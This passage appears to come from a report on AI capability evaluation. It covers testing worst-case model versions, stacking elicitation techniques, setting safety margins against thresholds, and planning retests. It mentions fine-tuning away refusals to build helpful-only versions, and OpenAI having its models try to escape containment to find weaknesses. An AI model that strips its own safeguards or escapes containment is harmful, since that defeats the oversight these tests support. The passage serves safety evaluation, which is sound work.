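Davidson and colleagues suspected the opposite pattern, with diminishing returns when several techniques improve the same task. In their unit, separate gains multiply. This is equivalent to adding points if each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points. If that number is 10 in this example, tools give a gain equivalent to about 6.3 times more training compute, and fine-tuning about 1.6 times. The product is 10, but the combined version has a gain of about 32. With diminishing returns, its gain would have been below 10.

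Davidson and colleagues had too little data to settle whether improvements from different techniques add up. In one set of results they reproduce, researchers added six techniques one after another to a code-writing model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the additions slightly lowered the score, perhaps by chance, while one raised it by 3.8 points. An evaluator therefore can't safely assume that improvements add up, or that they don't, and has to test the combination.

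### Dropping versions

The developer in the example had a good reason to skip three of the versions with refusals. Each has a counterpart without refusals, which should score at least as high. But removing refusals sometimes damages a model's abilities, so the developer should first compare the two forms on harmless questions that neither refuses. If the helpful-only form does worse on these questions, the developer should put the skipped versions back on the list.

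An evaluator can also skip the helpful-only version if the ordinary one hardly ever refuses. Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary o3 in their cyber tests because it refused only 0.7% of the time. Even if o3 would have succeeded every time it refused, its average success rate per attempt would have been at most 0.7 percentage points higher. An evaluator who relies on this reasoning also needs to check for evasive answers.

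A developer can also drop a version from the list if nobody in the threat model could obtain it or get similar help. Suppose the model in the example is closed, its provider does not let customers fine-tune it, and the developer has good evidence that the likely attackers can't steal the weights. The strongest remaining version is then the helpful-only one with tools, which scores 48, or 54 with the allowance, so the model is below the threshold. If the developer published the weights, the model would count as having reached the threshold.

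Anthropic suggests, in a footnote to its recommendations for the industry, that one analysis could cover a broad category of models so that each release doesn't need a new one. The developer would still have to show that the models in the category are alike in the ways that matter to the analysis. Having the same name or weights is not enough if one product has better tools than the others.

A small effect on its own is a poor reason to drop a change, because the effect may be larger when the change is combined with others. In the example, fine-tuning added only 2 points to the helpful-only version but 7 points to the version with tools.

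Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten possible changes make 1,024 versions. An evaluator can instead start with the version that has all ten and remove one change at a time, which takes 11 tests. If removing a change raises the score, the evaluator leaves it out and continues from there. This procedure can still miss the highest-scoring combination, but it starts near the versions most likely to be dangerous, and it would have found the 55 in the example on the first test.

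### Setting the margin

OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, but AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of such tests is to find an upper bound. A margin is a practical way to estimate one. If S is the highest score of any version on the list, m is the margin and T is the threshold, the developer treats the threshold as reached when

S + m ≥ T.

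The developer needs to choose m before it sees S. Otherwise, in the example, a company that wanted to release the model could look at the score of 55 and decide that 4 points were enough, which would give 59.

Past improvements are a reasonable basis for choosing the allowance. Suppose the developer retests three older models, with their weights unchanged, using scaffolds that are six months newer. If their scores rise by 3, 4 and 6 points, an allowance of 6 covers the largest rise. Three models are a small sample, though, and a breakthrough could raise scores by more than 6 points. The allowance also covers only six months of improvement in scaffolds. Chance errors in the test and abilities that the elicitation missed need separate allowances.

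An open-weight model needs a larger margin than a hosted one with the same score. The margin for a hosted model only has to cover the time until its developer can retest and respond, while published weights remain available for years.

Developers can also express a margin in training compute or in months. Shah and colleagues describe safety buffers in these units, which give a developer time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. If ten times as much compute adds 10 points, as assumed above, a 6-point margin corresponds to about four times as much compute.

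A developer can also allow for uncertainty by making the test easier for the model to pass. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated the threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. A model that succeeded 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the others would trigger the safeguards with an average success rate of only 5%. A developer that builds caution into the pass mark should avoid counting the same uncertainty again in m.

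Published policies often leave the size of the margin vague. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment under its ordinary safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which could mean 5 points or 25. Stelling and colleagues think thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. But they found that all twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without that definition, outsiders cannot judge whether a margin is large enough.

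A developer can apply a margin without giving it a number. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 6 August the company concluded it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its model Astra. It announced this the next day and classified Astra as Critical less than four weeks later. Waiting for proof would have left less time to prepare. The weakness of this kind of judgment is that another company could rule out such abilities based on the same results.

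### When to retest

A margin covers only the changes that the developer expected when it set it. Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolds or new methods of attack can make new safeguards necessary even if the model stays the same. The developer therefore needs to decide in advance which events will lead to another test. For the closed model in the example, the list might look like this:

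| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| A new technique raises a similar model's score by 3 points, half the allowance | The strongest version, with the new technique |
| The company starts to let customers fine-tune the model | The fine-tuned versions it had dropped |
| The company trains the model further | The strongest version, made from the new weights |
| The company loosens its filters or refusals | The released version |
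| Six months pass | The strongest version, with the best current methods |

The second row matters most here. The closed model counted as below the threshold because nobody could fine-tune it. Once customers can, the version that scored 55 may return to the list, which would bring the total with the allowance to 61, even though the weights have not changed. The company should consider this change before it offers fine-tuning.

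When retesting, the developer can start with the version that was strongest before, since it is the most likely to cross the threshold, and test the others only if its score has risen noticeably. A new technique may also change which version is strongest, so a large rise in that score is a reason to review the whole list.

Another useful time to reassess a model is when it moves to a new stage of use. OpenAI distinguishes between research, use by its own employees and release to outsiders, and says it checks at each stage whether its protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. A model that was safe enough in an isolated test environment may need another assessment before employees connect it to their email and code.

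A retest of published weights comes too late to stop the release. The results can still serve as a warning to those who have to defend against misuse, and they give the developer a better estimate of the margin for its next model.

### Objections to testing the worst case

No list can be complete, because someone can always suggest a slightly better version. But a developer only needs to include versions that could change its decision, and most possible versions are weaker than one already on the list or have no realistic user. The margin covers modest improvements, and retesting catches some of the larger ones. If the developer publishes its reasons for leaving versions out, critics can name a specific omission and explain why it matters.

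A sudden large improvement remains a risk that no margin of reasonable size would cover, so a claim that a model is below a threshold should have a date and an expiry date. This helps little with open-weight models, which will still be in use after the claim expires.

Another objection is that the worst case exaggerates ordinary risk. In the example, a typical user gets a version that scores 12, so a headline figure of 55 would mislead readers about what the public can do today. The developer should report both scores. The higher one helps it decide which safeguards the model needs. Estimating actual harm also requires knowing how many people could get each version and how likely they are to misuse it, and estimating marginal risk requires a further comparison with other available models.

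The objection is stronger for closed models, where the worst case may depend on a theft of the weights that never happens. With open-weight models, the worst case can become common once one skilled group publishes a fine-tuned version that anyone can download.

Still, a developer can be too cautious. If it assumes an attacker with unlimited money and talent, almost any model will seem to need the strictest safeguards, and legitimate researchers will lose access to useful help. A developer can avoid this by using a realistic threat model. Testing only the released version is not a solution, because it would hide any risk from altered versions.

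The most serious objection is that evaluators create a hazard when they build a dangerous version. The break-ins during tests in July 2026 showed that this hazard is real, and OpenAI later acknowledged that developing and testing capable models internally carries risks. Someone could also steal the altered weights or learn from a description of how the evaluators made them.

How much danger the test adds depends on whether the developer plans to publish the model's weights. If the weights are about to be published, outsiders will soon be able to build much the same version, so building it first in a secure laboratory adds fairly little. If the model is closed, the altered version may be the only unrestricted copy, and anyone who stole it would not have to remove the refusals.

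OpenAI now reduces the hazard through containment, training its frontier models on isolated machines without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape so that it can find weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues described their fine-tuning only in general terms to avoid helping attackers.

Evaluators can also avoid building some of these versions. To estimate what DeepSeek R1 could do with a browser, Wallace and colleagues tested Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial product that apparently combined the two, instead of altering the model themselves. In the eight-version example, if the helpful-only version with tools had scored 62, the developer would already have known that the model needed stronger safeguards and would have had no reason to fine-tune a more dangerous version, unless it also had to check a higher threshold.
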